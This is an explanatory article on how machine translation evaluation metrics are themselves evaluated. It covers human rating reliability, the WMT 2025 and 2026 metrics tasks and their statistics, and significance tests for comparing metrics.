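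Pearson's r without grouping led the table and also responded to granularity, so Gao and colleagues named it the strongest measure overall. However, none of the three criteria tests whether a metric scores well because it recognises quality. The source-only sentinel, for example, would probably rank high in both halves of the data. Grouping by item, which is fairer, lowered the consistency of r in the table only from 0.774 to 0.768, even though some datasets had just five systems and so only five outputs behind each coefficient.

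Group-by-item is therefore the safer choice for ranking metrics, but it can't show whether a score of 80 means the same thing for a contract as for a joke, which someone filtering data needs to know. Perrella and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a fairer test of absolute quality to future work. In the meantime, an ungrouped correlation is easier to judge next to that of a source-only sentinel, a program that is never given a translation. On the 2023 Chinese–English data, xCOMET's correlation of 0.650 is less impressive beside the sentinel's 0.540.

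## How reliable are the human ratings that serve as the standard?

A meta-metric treats the human ratings as correct, whatever coefficient and grouping it uses. But two professional translators often rate the same translation differently, and a metric loses credit whenever it disagrees with a rater, even if the rater made the mistake.

### How noise lowers a metric's score

The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that would appear again if someone repeated the scoring. One way to estimate it is to have a second group of people rate the same outputs and to correlate the two sets of ratings. Charles Spearman, after whom ρ is named, showed in 1904 how reliability limits a correlation:

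observed r = true r × √(R_human × R_metric)

Here R_human and R_metric are the reliabilities of the human ratings and the metric, and the true r is the metric's correlation with the average rating that a very large number of raters would give.

Suppose the human ratings have a reliability of 0.49. The metric always gives the same translation the same score, so its reliability is 1. If its true correlation with human judgements is 0.80, the observed correlation will be 0.80 × √0.49 = 0.56. A metric with a true correlation of 1 would have an observed correlation of 0.70.

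Random noise in the human ratings lowers every metric's correlation by the same factor, so with unlimited data it wouldn't change their order. But it also shrinks the gaps between metrics. A second metric with a true correlation of 0.75 would get 0.525, which cuts the first metric's lead from 0.05 to 0.035. With a limited test set, chance can more easily reverse the smaller lead.

Pairwise accuracy shrinks in a similar way. If the human ratings are wrong about which system is better in 10% of pairs, a metric that ranks 90% of pairs correctly has a measured accuracy of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The second term counts the pairs where the metric and the raters make the same mistake. A metric that ranks 80% of pairs correctly has a measured accuracy of 0.74.

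These calculations assume that the raters' errors are independent of the metric's. If raters tend to miss mistranslations in fluent text, a metric that also misses them gains an advantage over one that finds them. Such shared errors can change the ranking of metrics, and collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't remove them.

### How far professional raters agree

*Error Span Annotation* (2024), which introduced ESA, describes agreement between raters as generally low, both for MQM and for a version of direct assessment. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English from the 2021 study that brought MQM to WMT. This was still clearly better than agreement under simpler rating scales.

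Raters agree much more about whole systems than about single texts. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators rate the outputs of WMT's 2022 systems with MQM. Three raters scored every output, for a total of nearly 140,000 segment ratings. The table shows how closely two raters agreed on the order of the systems.

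| | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 15 | 13 |
| Documents | 181 | 181 |
| Raters in the pool | 7 | 6 |
| Average τ between two raters, one document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Average τ between two raters, all documents both rated | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.69 means two raters prefer the same system in about 85% of pairs, and a τ of 0.85 means about 93%. On a single document, the figures are only 70% and 65%. Much of the disagreement seems to come from severity, since one rater may call an error minor when another calls it major.

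Riley and colleagues then asked how often a repeated study would reach the same conclusions. They simulated hundreds of smaller studies by drawing ratings from their data, and compared the studies in pairs. The stable ranking probability is the share of pairs in which every statistically significant difference between systems in the first study has the same direction in the second.

Giving all systems' translations of a document to the same rater helped most. For English–German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations freely. Under free assignment, a lenient rater may get more of one system's translations and raise its average. According to Riley and colleagues, this approach is consistent with the recommendations in Rebecca Knowles's *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (2021), which examined how the assignment of raters to systems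 and documents affects rankings.

They also found that, with a fixed number of ratings, it is better to rate more documents once than half as many twice. That advice is for ranking translation systems, where averaging over documents removes much of the noise, and it applies only partly to segment-level tests of metrics. In the example above, averaging two independent ratings per segment would raise the reliability from 0.49 to 0.66, and the highest correlation a metric could reach from 0.70 to 0.81. Doubling the number of segments instead would make the measurement more precise but leave that limit at 0.70.

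A stable ranking can still be wrong. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a procedure that makes rankings vary less may also move them away from the true order.

### Rating two translations side by side

Individual raters may also be inconsistent. If two systems make the same mistake and the rater marks it in only one translation, the scores show a difference that doesn't exist. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing raters two translations together prevents this.

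The study used news translations from WMT's 2023 task, with 377 Chinese–English and 104 English–German segments. For each language pair, it compared five pairs of systems whose scores on an automatic metric did not differ significantly. The same three professional translators rated each translation in three ways: with ordinary MQM, with MQM on two translations side by side, and by choosing the better of two translations without marking errors.

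| | Ordinary MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Choosing the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (α), Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (α), English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked alike, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked alike, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
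| Time per translation, compared with ordinary MQM | – | about 20% more | about 60% less |

Krippendorff's α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Song and colleagues computed it from whether each rater preferred the first translation, preferred the second or rated them equal. The values are low partly because the researchers had chosen systems of similar quality. The Chinese–English results exclude the segments rated by one unusual annotator, leaving 220.

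Consistency improved the most, as raters marked a shared error in the same place far more often when they saw both translations side by side. Part of the improvement may come from the raters' greater experience, since the ordinary MQM ratings dated from 2023 and the side-by-side ratings from 2024.

All three methods picked the same winner in nine of the ten pairs of systems, and the one reversal was not significant. The strength of the evidence varied more. For a human translation and GPT-4's output in English–German, the p-value was 0.04 under ordinary MQM and 0.41 under side-by-side MQM. A metric with a p-value of 0.04 for this pair would therefore get full SPA credit against the ordinary ratings but only 0.63 against the side-by-side ratings, although both favoured the human translation. WMT's switch in 2026 to rating three translations side by side should reduce this kind of noise.

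Another remedy is to have someone revise the first ratings. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) tested having raters revise error marks that they, another rater or an automatic system had made, and found evidence that this improved the annotations. Revising automatic marks takes no more human work than rating from scratch. However, it could bias the standard used to test metrics, because mistakes that the reviser overlooks would favour the system that made them and similar systems.

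### Have metrics reached human level?

If raters disagree this much, a metric might predict one rater's scores as well as another rater does. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested this by adding human raters to WMT's metric rankings. They used seven test sets from 2020 to 2024 in which several people had rated the same translations. They took one set of MQM ratings as the standard and scored the other sets of ratings and the metrics against it.

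Raters usually divide a test set between them, so two complete sets of ratings can include work by the same person, which would make human agreement look too high. Proietti and colleagues therefore split the raters into separate groups and kept the largest set of segments that every group had rated in full. This left 145 to 1,065 segments per test set.

The table shows some of the results, with ranks in brackets.

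| Test set | Rater group or metric | SPA | Tie-calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | Second MQM group | 0.965 (1) | 0.589 (1) |
| | Third MQM group | 0.904 (2) | 0.568 (2) |
| | BLEURT-20 | 0.855 (2) | 0.517 (3) |
| 2022 English–German | MetricX-23, reference-free | 0.949 (1) | 0.576 (3) |
| | Second MQM group | 0.945 (1) | 0.556 (6) |
| | Third MQM group | 0.926 (1) | 0.611 (1) |
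| | Raters scoring from 0 to 100 | 0.666 (6) | 0.460 (16) |
| 2023 Chinese–English | Third MQM group | 0.955 (1) | 0.517 (5) |
| | Second MQM group | 0.952 (1) | 0.529 (2) |
| | GEMBA-MQM | 0.932 (1) | 0.528 (3) |
| | xCOMET (ensemble) | 0.912 (2) | 0.546 (1) |
| 2024 English–Spanish | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.861 (1) | 0.672 (4) |
| | ESA raters | 0.801 (2) | 0.638 (8) |
| | MetricX-24 | 0.798 (2) | 0.692 (1) |

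The MQM raters consistently took the top places only in 2020. In later years, the best metrics often matched them under soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) and beat them under tie-calibrated accuracy. The overall pattern held when Proietti and colleagues used other raters as the standard.

They still consider it too early to claim that metrics have reached human parity, for three reasons. First, tie-calibrated accuracy favours continuous scores, while MQM raters can give only certain totals. Second, some of the human ratings may be poor. On the 2023 English–German data, most of the human raters fell in the same significance cluster as BLEU under SPA, although that test set had only 145 segments. Third, the translations may have been too easy to rank. For English–Spanish, even the candidate-only sentinel, which sees the translation but not the source or reference, matched the ESA raters under SPA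 and beat them under tie-calibrated accuracy.

A metric can also match the standard more closely than a human rater does by imitating the people who set it. Proietti and colleagues cite a 2024 study that tuned a metric to the raters of a test set and reached exceptionally high agreement with them. Such a metric may have learned those raters' habits without getting better at measuring translation quality.

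Random noise in human ratings is another reason for caution, because it can let a metric outscore a second group of human raters. In the earlier example, a metric with a true correlation of 0.80 had an observed correlation of 0.56. By the attenuation formula, a second group as reliable as the first and with no bias of its own would get only √(0.49 × 0.49) = 0.49, because both sets of ratings are noisy. Averaging removes this noise, so with enough ratings the raters' average would approach a correlation of 1 with the true scores, while the metric would stay at 0.80.

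WMT25 provides a more demanding test for some languages. It collected two ESA ratings for each translation, partly so that one could serve as a human baseline. The second set arrived too late for a complete analysis, and the main results use only the first. But Lavie and colleagues compared how well the second raters and the metrics found catastrophic translations, defined as those the first rater scored below 10 out of 100.

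They used the F1 score, which is high only if a rater or metric finds most of the catastrophic translations and raises few false alarms. They gave each metric its best threshold. The table shows F1 in per cent for translations from English.

| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Estonian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98 | 78 | 86 | 24 | 46 | 13 |
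| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 23 | 54 | 15 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 19 | 49 | 16 |
| Source-only sentinel | 76 | 18 | 8 | 14 | 26 | 13 |

The human raters clearly outperformed the metrics in the first three languages, where some systems had used the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. The highest metric scores in these languages were 84, 67 and 74. The 84, for Arabic, is less impressive than it looks, because a sentinel that never saw the translations scored 76. In Icelandic and Russian, the two language models agreed with the first rater slightly better than the second rater did. Whether metrics have reached human level therefore depends on the kind of error, and shared-task averages can hide failures that a person would notice at once.

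### Adequacy, fluency and the choice of systems

Even perfectly consistent ratings would not settle what makes one translation better than another. MQM adds up penalties for errors in adequacy (meaning) and fluency (grammar and naturalness), but a reader of a medical leaflet and a reader of a novel might want these errors weighted differently.

The balance between kinds of error depends on the systems being compared as well as on the penalties. If every system loses exactly 2 points to fluency errors, fluency has no effect on which system ranks higher, however large the penalty. The human ranking mostly follows whichever kind of error varies more between systems, so the choice of systems affects which metrics do well.

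Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, measure this balance with a number they call β (beta). If Var(a) is the variance of the systems' average adequacy penalties and Var(f) that of their fluency penalties, then

β = Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(f))

A β near 1 means the systems differ mostly in adequacy, and one near 0 means mostly in fluency. In 11 datasets from WMT's 2021 to 2024 tasks, β ranged from 0.23 for English–German news in 2021 to more than 0.99 for Japanese–Chinese in 2024. For English–German, it rose to 0.93 in 2022 and fell to 0.78 in 2024. A metric that is good at finding mistranslations could therefore have done better in 2022 than in 2021 without any change to its program.

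Shayegh and Kazemi vary β by giving some systems more weight than others. In the weighted version of SPA, each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two systems' weights. Many sets of weights can produce the same β, so Shayegh and Kazemi choose the set closest to equal weights. Here is an invented example with three systems.

| System | Adequacy penalty | Fluency penalty | Weight for β = 0.8 | Weight for β = 0.5 |
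|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Q | 5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| R | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

With equal weights, β is 0.8, and each of the three pairs makes up a third of SPA. Lowering β to 0.5 means nearly ignoring Q, the system with the serious adequacy problem. The pair of P and R, which differ only in fluency, then makes up about 78% of the score.

The drawback of this method is that the result depends more on a few systems the further β moves from its original value. In the example, the effective number of systems, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls from 3 to about 2.3.

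Shayegh and Kazemi checked their method on copies of real metrics, altered by known amounts to track adequacy more and fluency less. As β rose, SPA increasingly ranked the copies that leaned towards adequacy above the others. They then compared versions of MetricX and xCOMET over a range of β values. The ranking changed several times on the 2023 Chinese–English data but stayed largely the same on the 2024 English–German data.

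The Chinese–English ranking changed even though the weights were close to equal, with an effective number of at least 14 out of 15 systems. But Shayegh and Kazemi picked these two datasets to illustrate opposite outcomes, so the datasets don't show how common either outcome is.

Controlling β doesn't make metric rankings stable in general, so most of the instability must have other causes. When Shayegh and Kazemi left out one system at a time, the average τ between the resulting metric rankings was between 0.67 and 0.89, depending on the dataset. The same β can also mean a different preference in different datasets. Shayegh and Kazemi suggest that users write a few pairs of translations, one slightly more accurate and the other slightly more fluent, decide which they prefer, and adjust β until the results favour metrics that share their preference.

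### Which segments people rate

WMT25 also spent its human rating budget on only half of the source segments, the half that the systems had translated most differently. The organisers found these segments by comparing the systems' translations with each other using chrF. Each selected segment received ratings for all the systems chosen for human evaluation.

Rating identical translations wastes money because the ratings can't help determine which system is better. Skipping them lets the same number of ratings cover more of the segments where systems differ. It also reduces ties, which may be one reason human ties were much rarer in 2025 than in the 2022 MQM data. ESA's finer scale is probably another.

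The drawback is that the results no longer describe ordinary text. WMT25 had already used a program to pick source texts that are hard to translate, so the human ratings cover hard texts that the systems also translated with different words. If one system leads another by 6 points on the rated half and they are equal on the rest, its lead over the whole test set is 3 points. If the other system is better on the unrated half, the ranking could even be wrong.

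Differences in wording are also an imperfect guide to differences in quality. Two correct translations can share few words, and leaving out a single "not" reverses the meaning but changes only a few characters. The selection can therefore drop segments where one system made a short but serious error. Metrics that detect such errors well would get less credit than they deserve.

The segments below the cut-off had no chance of selection, so researchers can't correct for their absence by giving more weight to under-sampled groups, as is often done in surveys. Rating a small random sample of these segments would show whether metrics perform differently on texts that systems translate similarly.

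## How is a shared-task comparison of metrics run?

Besides choosing which segments to rate, the WMT25 organisers had to choose languages, translation systems and meta-metrics, and each choice could affect which metric ranked first. Lavie and colleagues describe these steps in enough detail to follow the task from start to finish.

### The 2025 task, step by step

WMT's general translation task supplied the texts and the translations. The texts were news, short stories, social media posts and video transcripts. Thirteen of the 16 language pairs were from English, into languages as different as Chinese, Icelandic and Maasai. The other three were Czech–German, Czech–Ukrainian and Japanese–Chinese.

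For each language pair, the organisers used automatic metrics to select the output of about 20 translation systems for human evaluation, with a slight preference for small open-weight models. Like Microsoft's preselection with BLEU, this method may exclude a good system because an automatic metric gives it too low a score.

Professional translators wrote references for 14 of the pairs. The general task deliberately produced none for Italian, and the Maasai references were not ready in time. Metrics such as BLEU need a reference, so Lavie and colleagues reported those two pairs separately.

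The 48 metrics came from three sources:

- nine baselines that the organisers ran themselves, including BLEU, COMET-22 and two sentinels
- 27 entries from research teams, which could each submit one primary metric and up to two secondary ones
- 12 general-purpose language models, which the organisers prompted for an ESA-style score without giving them examples or training them on ratings

The organisers then turned each metric's scores into a rank:

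1. For each language pair, compute soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) for whole systems and tie-calibrated accuracy for segments, comparing only translations of the same source.
2. Average each statistic over the language pairs, giving every pair the same weight.
3. Average the two results to get an overall score.
4. Rank the metrics on all three numbers, and let metrics share a rank when a significance test does not separate them.

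GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.849 for systems and 0.489 for segments, so its overall score was the average of the two, 0.669. Language pairs have equal weight, so English–Bhojpuri counts as much as English–Chinese. The two statistics also have equal weight, so a gain of 0.01 in SPA can offset a loss of 0.01 in segment accuracy, although they measure different things. In 2025 the gap between the best and worst metrics was about 0.38 on both statistics, so neither dominated the overall score.

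The organisers ran these calculations in mt-metrics-eval, a public software toolkit, and uploaded the task's data to it. Developers can run a new metric on the same translations and get a score comparable with the official ones, and critics can recompute the whole ranking with a different meta-metric. But scores that developers compute afterwards are less trustworthy than official entries, because a developer who already has the human ratings can keep adjusting a metric until it agrees with them.

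### How the official statistics changed

SPA and tie-calibrated accuracy had been WMT's official statistics for only two years by then. The table shows what came before and after them.

| Years | System level | Segment level | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2013 | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ, from 2010 | – |
| 2014–2020 | Pearson's r | Kendall's τ, with two rules for ties | ρ ignores the size of differences |
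| 2021 | PA | τb, no grouping | One bad system can dominate r, and people use metrics to choose between systems |
| 2022 | PA for a quarter of the final score | 200 other measurements at both levels, under all three groupings | Three language pairs gave too few pairs of systems |
| 2023 | PA and r | Tie-calibrated accuracy and r | τ gave no credit for correctly predicted ties |
| 2024–2025 | SPA | Tie-calibrated accuracy | PA left many metrics tied, and r depends on outliers |
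| 2026 | SPA | Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) | Tie-calibrated accuracy ignores the size of differences |

The reason in the last row is the one that Dilanni and Deutsch gave when they proposed PDP.

The 2022 round was the most complicated. It had 201 evaluation tasks, each with its own ranking of the metrics. The 2023 round had only ten. One used pairwise accuracy over all three language pairs together. Each language pair also had three tasks of its own, which used Pearson's r at the system level, Pearson's r at the segment level, and tie-calibrated accuracy at the segment level.

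In 2024, WMT dropped Pearson's r, leaving two statistics per language pair. Lavie and colleagues kept this approach and explain that ranking requires the fewest assumptions about how scores are distributed. A form of r returned in 2026 through PDP.

These changes make it hard to compare a metric's results from year to year. BLEU's official result was a rank correlation in 2010, a linear correlation in 2015 and a share of correctly ordered pairs in 2021. The languages and human ratings also differed each time, so a rise or fall between those years may be due entirely to changes in how BLEU was tested.

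### What the 2025 results showed

The table shows some of the results for the 14 language pairs that have references, with ranks in brackets. TASER-Ref is a prompt for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that includes the reference.

| Metric | Overall | System level (SPA) | Segment level (tie-calibrated accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASER-Ref | 0.698 (1) | 0.846 (1) | 0.549 (5) |
| YiSi-1 | 0.674 (2) | 0.791 (4) | 0.558 (1) |
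| chrF | 0.672 (2) | 0.789 (4) | 0.554 (2) |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.672 (2) | 0.811 (3) | 0.533 (9) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.669 (3) | 0.849 (1) | 0.489 (18) |
| BERTScore | 0.662 (4) | 0.770 (6) | 0.553 (3) |
| COMET-22 | 0.624 (8) | 0.709 (9) | 0.539 (8) |
| MetricX-25 | 0.621 (8) | 0.711 (9) | 0.530 (10) |
| Claude 4 | 0.593 (12) | 0.833 (2) | 0.352 (31) |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.533 (17) | 0.572 (16) | 0.494 (17) |
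| AyaExpanse-8B | 0.387 (24) | 0.576 (15) | 0.199 (36) |

Large language models were best at ranking whole systems. For single segments, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top three ranks, and GPT-4.1 ranked just below a sentinel metric that doesn't use the source text. TASER-Ref was the only metric near the top at both levels, which put it first overall.

Ties probably explain much of the language models' weakness on segments. Claude 4 scored 0.352, below the roughly 0.40 that random ordering would get. A metric can score below chance by ordering translations backwards or by tying too many of them, and Claude 4's system-level score makes the first explanation unlikely. AyaExpanse-8B scored 0.199, barely above the 0.193 that a metric would get by tying every pair. Calibration can't help a model that gives most translations an 85, because it can't remove ties.

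The choice of model mattered, but how a metric turns the model's answers into scores seems to matter too. GEMBA-v2 runs on GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4.1, yet it scored 0.533 on segments against GPT-4.1's 0.489.

The chrF metric beat trained metrics such as COMET-22 by a small margin for segments (0.554 against 0.539) and a large one for systems (0.789 against 0.709). Ties can't explain this, because those trained metrics almost never give two translations the same score. Lavie and colleagues list five possible causes: harder texts, longer segments, a wider range of languages, fewer segments per language pair and a wider range of translation quality.

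Length alone seems an unlikely explanation, because *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023) found that as paragraphs got longer, accuracy did not seem to fall at the system level and rose at the segment level. Having fewer segments makes results noisier, but noise should not consistently favour chrF across 14 language pairs. The range of languages is a more likely explanation, because many of the pairs were new to WMT and chrF needs no training data. Lavie and colleagues note that trained metrics do worse in unfamiliar domains and are less consistent when scoring translations into languages with little data.

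The organisers tested two other explanations. Replacing SPA with PA made almost no difference. When they left out translation systems whose developers had probably tuned them on automatic metrics, COMET-22's score rose to 0.770, still below chrF's 0.786. They concluded that the result needs further analysis.

### Three translations on one screen

WMT26 kept the general plan but changed the human ratings, the references and the segment-level statistic. It collected the ratings with contrastive ESA, which shows translations side by side, limits the 0-to-100 score to steps of 5 and gives raters more detailed descriptions of what the scores mean. For example, a translation that needs little or no proofreading gets 85 to 100, while one that someone would have to redo completely gets 0 to 20. Raters can also go back to earlier screens and change their scores.

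Zouhar and colleagues first tested only the new instructions and anchors, showing raters one translation per screen. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 13.4 points on average, compared with 15.9 under ordinary ESA, but the work took about 10% longer. They then had professional translators rate English–Japanese translations by nine systems and a human translator, with one to four translations per screen.

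| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Average difference between two raters | Average difference when a rater repeats a rating | Stability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

Raters worked fastest and agreed most with each other when they saw three translations per screen, so Zouhar and colleagues recommend three. The evidence for showing more than one is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Raters were no more consistent with themselves at three than at one, and the advantage in stability (the average τb between the ranking of systems from part of the data and the ranking from all of it) is small.

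The method also changed the ranking. With one translation per screen, the human translator came fifth, just behind Claude 4 (75.5 against 76.1). With three per screen, the human translator came third and led Claude 4 by 81.3 to 78.9. A metric that scored Claude 4 above the human translator would have agreed with the first ranking but not the second.

Rating translations side by side could introduce biases. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation's score hardly depended on its position on the screen or its similarity to the other translations. However, a stronger translation lowered the scores of the others on the same screen, an effect that was very small but consistent. This should slightly widen the gaps between systems without changing their order, since weak systems appear alongside stronger ones more often.

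### The 2026 task

*In the Blind* (2026) counts 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors in the published data from the full human evaluation, or between five and six errors per item. About a fifth of the translated segments had more than one rating. In 2025, every rated translation in the ESA language pairs had two ratings.

Entrants had from 23 July to 2 August to score the test set. They could not see any of these ratings, which WMT (2026) did not expect to be complete until around September. In the meantime, a public leaderboard gave provisional results by comparing the entries with stand-in scores from simple metrics, so entrants could use it to spot a broken file but not to tell whether their metric was good.

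WMT (2026) removed English–Korean from its list of language pairs because it could not get human ratings for it, and English–Japanese because it might not get them. It also asked teams that could not run all 21 language pairs to start with eight, which included Czech–Vietnamese, English–Icelandic and English–Northern Sámi.

Translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch. In 2026 WMT instead used machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected. *In the Blind* describes one set selected by a program, called PseudoRef, which the raters scored like any other system. A metric that uses these references compares one machine translation with another and may favour systems whose wording resembles the reference.

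WMT also entered metrics from its error-marking task into the scoring task by default. WMT26 converted their error marks into a score by starting at 100 and subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, with a minimum of 0. But a single major error that covers the whole segment gives a score of 0.

By this formula, the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" from the first section, with two major errors and one minor one, would score 100 − 10 − 10 − 2.5 = 77.5. In WMT25's illustration, it scored 25. The formula ignores length, so two major errors lower the score by the same amount in a four-word sentence as in a long paragraph. This does not matter when a meta-metric compares only translations of the same text, but it would distort comparisons between texts. Converted scores are also coarse, since only 41 values are possible.

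### The 2026 results

*Hy-MT3* reproduces some of the official results for the eight priority language pairs. The overall score is again the average of the two levels.

| Metric | Overall | System level (SPA) | Segment level (PDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.830 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| bytepop_pro10 (ensemble) | 0.826 | 0.918 | 0.733 |
| chrF | 0.746 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
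| COMET-22 | 0.736 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.697 | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| xCOMET XXL | 0.681 | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| BERTScore | 0.677 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 0.575 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The winner, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was one of the organisers' planned baselines. It and GPT-5.6 Sol scored the translations without a reference. The top three are within 0.004 of each other overall, so ranking them would require a significance test. Tencent, which developed Hy-MT3, reports 0.832 for its own metric, TransRubric, which uses the same Gemini model with a detailed checklist of errors. TransRubric was not an official entry, and its score is only 0.002 higher than that of the plain prompt.

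In *Hy-MT3*'s results table, the metric gemba-poly, which uses the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, scored below both chrF and COMET-22 overall. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that all metrics that use large language models clearly beat the conventional ones.

The most striking change from 2025 is at the segment level, where the best prompted models now lead chrF by more than 0.13. The new statistic, PDP, may be part of the reason, since it should penalize coarse scores much less than tie-calibrated accuracy did. But the models, languages, ratings and references also changed. The public data are enough to recompute the 2025 results with PDP, which would show how much of the language models' poor performance that year came from the statistic.

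As in 2025, chrF ranked systems better than COMET-22 did, by 0.890 to 0.862, although COMET-22 was slightly ahead on segments. The puzzling 2025 result was therefore not just a fluke of one test set.

The 2026 speech translation track at IWSLT, which tests reference-free metrics on English–German and English–Chinese, has not followed WMT's latest choice. It still uses τb for segments, which WMT last used in 2022. The same metric could therefore do well on segments at one conference and badly at the other, purely because the two conferences handle ties and the size of differences differently.

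## When many metrics are compared, which differences are real?

The top three entries at WMT26 finished within 0.004 of each other, and a different sample of texts could easily have changed their order. Significance tests estimate how large a gap chance alone could produce. A test that compares two metrics must also account for both metrics having scored the same translations.

### Two metrics on the same data

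To show that a new metric correlates better with human ratings than BLEU does, a researcher has to test the difference between the two correlations. Testing whether each correlation is significantly above zero is not enough, as Graham and Baldwin (2014) explain in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*. Almost every metric passes that test, and even if the new metric passes and BLEU fails, their correlations may be nearly equal, one just above the threshold and the other just below it. Comparing separate confidence intervals has the same weakness.

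The difference between two metrics' correlations with human judgements is often more stable than either correlation. If the raters were careless with some systems, both correlations fall, and they fall by about the same amount when the metrics are similar. A paired test takes this into account.

The Williams test, which dates from 1959, does so for Pearson's r. Let a and b be the two metrics' correlations with the human ratings, c the correlation between the metrics themselves, and n the number of systems. Then

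t = (a − b) × √((n − 1)(1 + c)) / √( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (a + b)²(1 − c)³/4 )

where K = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc. Student's t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom turns t into a p-value.

Suppose there are 12 systems, and the metrics have correlations of 0.95 and 0.90 with the human ratings.

| Correlation between the metrics | t | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.98 | 2.77 | 0.01 |

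The same 0.05 gap in correlation is strong evidence of a real difference when the two metrics are nearly identical, but weak evidence when they are only fairly similar. A test that wrongly assumed the two correlations came from separate sets of systems would give a p-value of 0.22 in both cases.

Graham and Baldwin applied the test to the metrics from WMT's 2012 task. For Spanish–English, TerrorCat had the highest correlation, but it was not significantly better than the next four metrics. The share of metric pairs with a significant difference ranged from 3% for Czech–English to 82% for English–French. No metric significantly beat BLEU in every language pair.

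They also warned against ranking metrics by how many others they significantly beat. The test detects small differences more easily between similar metrics, so a metric that resembles many of its competitors would significantly beat more of them than an equally good metric that resembles none.

### Resampling texts, systems or both

The Williams test assumes normally distributed scores and works only for Pearson's r, so it can't be used for soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) or tie-calibrated accuracy. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) developed methods that work for any statistic and tried them on three sets of human-rated summaries.

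The confidence intervals come from the bootstrap, which draws rows or columns at random from the grid of scores, with replacement, until the new grid is as large as the old one, and then recomputes the correlation. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval's meaning depends on whether the bootstrap redraws rows or columns.

| Redrawn | Held fixed | The interval describes |
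|---|---|---|
| Texts | Systems | The same systems on new texts |
| Systems | Texts | New systems on the same texts |
| Both | Neither | New systems on new texts |

People usually apply a metric to new systems and new texts. To imitate this, Deutsch and colleagues split the systems and texts in half at random, computed a 95% interval for the correlation from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. They did this 1,000 times for QAEval, a metric based on question answering. The table shows how often the interval contained the system-level correlation.

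| Redrawn | 58 systems, 48 texts | 16 systems, 100 texts | 25 systems, 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Redrawing only the texts gave intervals that were much too narrow, which means the choice of systems caused more of the uncertainty than the choice of texts. Deutsch and colleagues preferred redrawing both because its results came closest to 95%. That target is probably too high, because the correlation in the other half is also a noisy estimate. Even a perfect 95% interval would contain a second, equally noisy estimate only about 83% of the time. Judged against 83%, redrawing only the systems did fairly well, and redrawing both sometimes gave intervals that were too wide.

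The intervals were wide in any case. For ROUGE-2, which scores a summary by the word pairs it shares with a reference, the interval for system-level τ ran from 0.49 to 0.74 on the data with 58 systems and from −0.09 to 0.84 on the data with 16. On the smaller dataset, ROUGE-2 could therefore be ordering anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs wrongly.

To compare two metrics, Deutsch and colleagues used permutation tests, which work like the test between two systems that SPA uses, except that they swap scores between metrics. After putting both metrics on the same scale, the procedure swaps their scores at random and counts how often the gap between their correlations with the human ratings is larger than the real one. There are again three versions:

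- PERM-INPUTS swaps all the scores for a text together.
- PERM-SYSTEMS swaps all the scores for a system together.
- PERM-BOTH decides separately for every single output.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. To measure it, Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, with a version they had deliberately made worse by using only a random subset of each summary's words. The PERM-BOTH test detected the difference most often. At the system level, the Williams test and a test based on the bootstrap almost never detected it.

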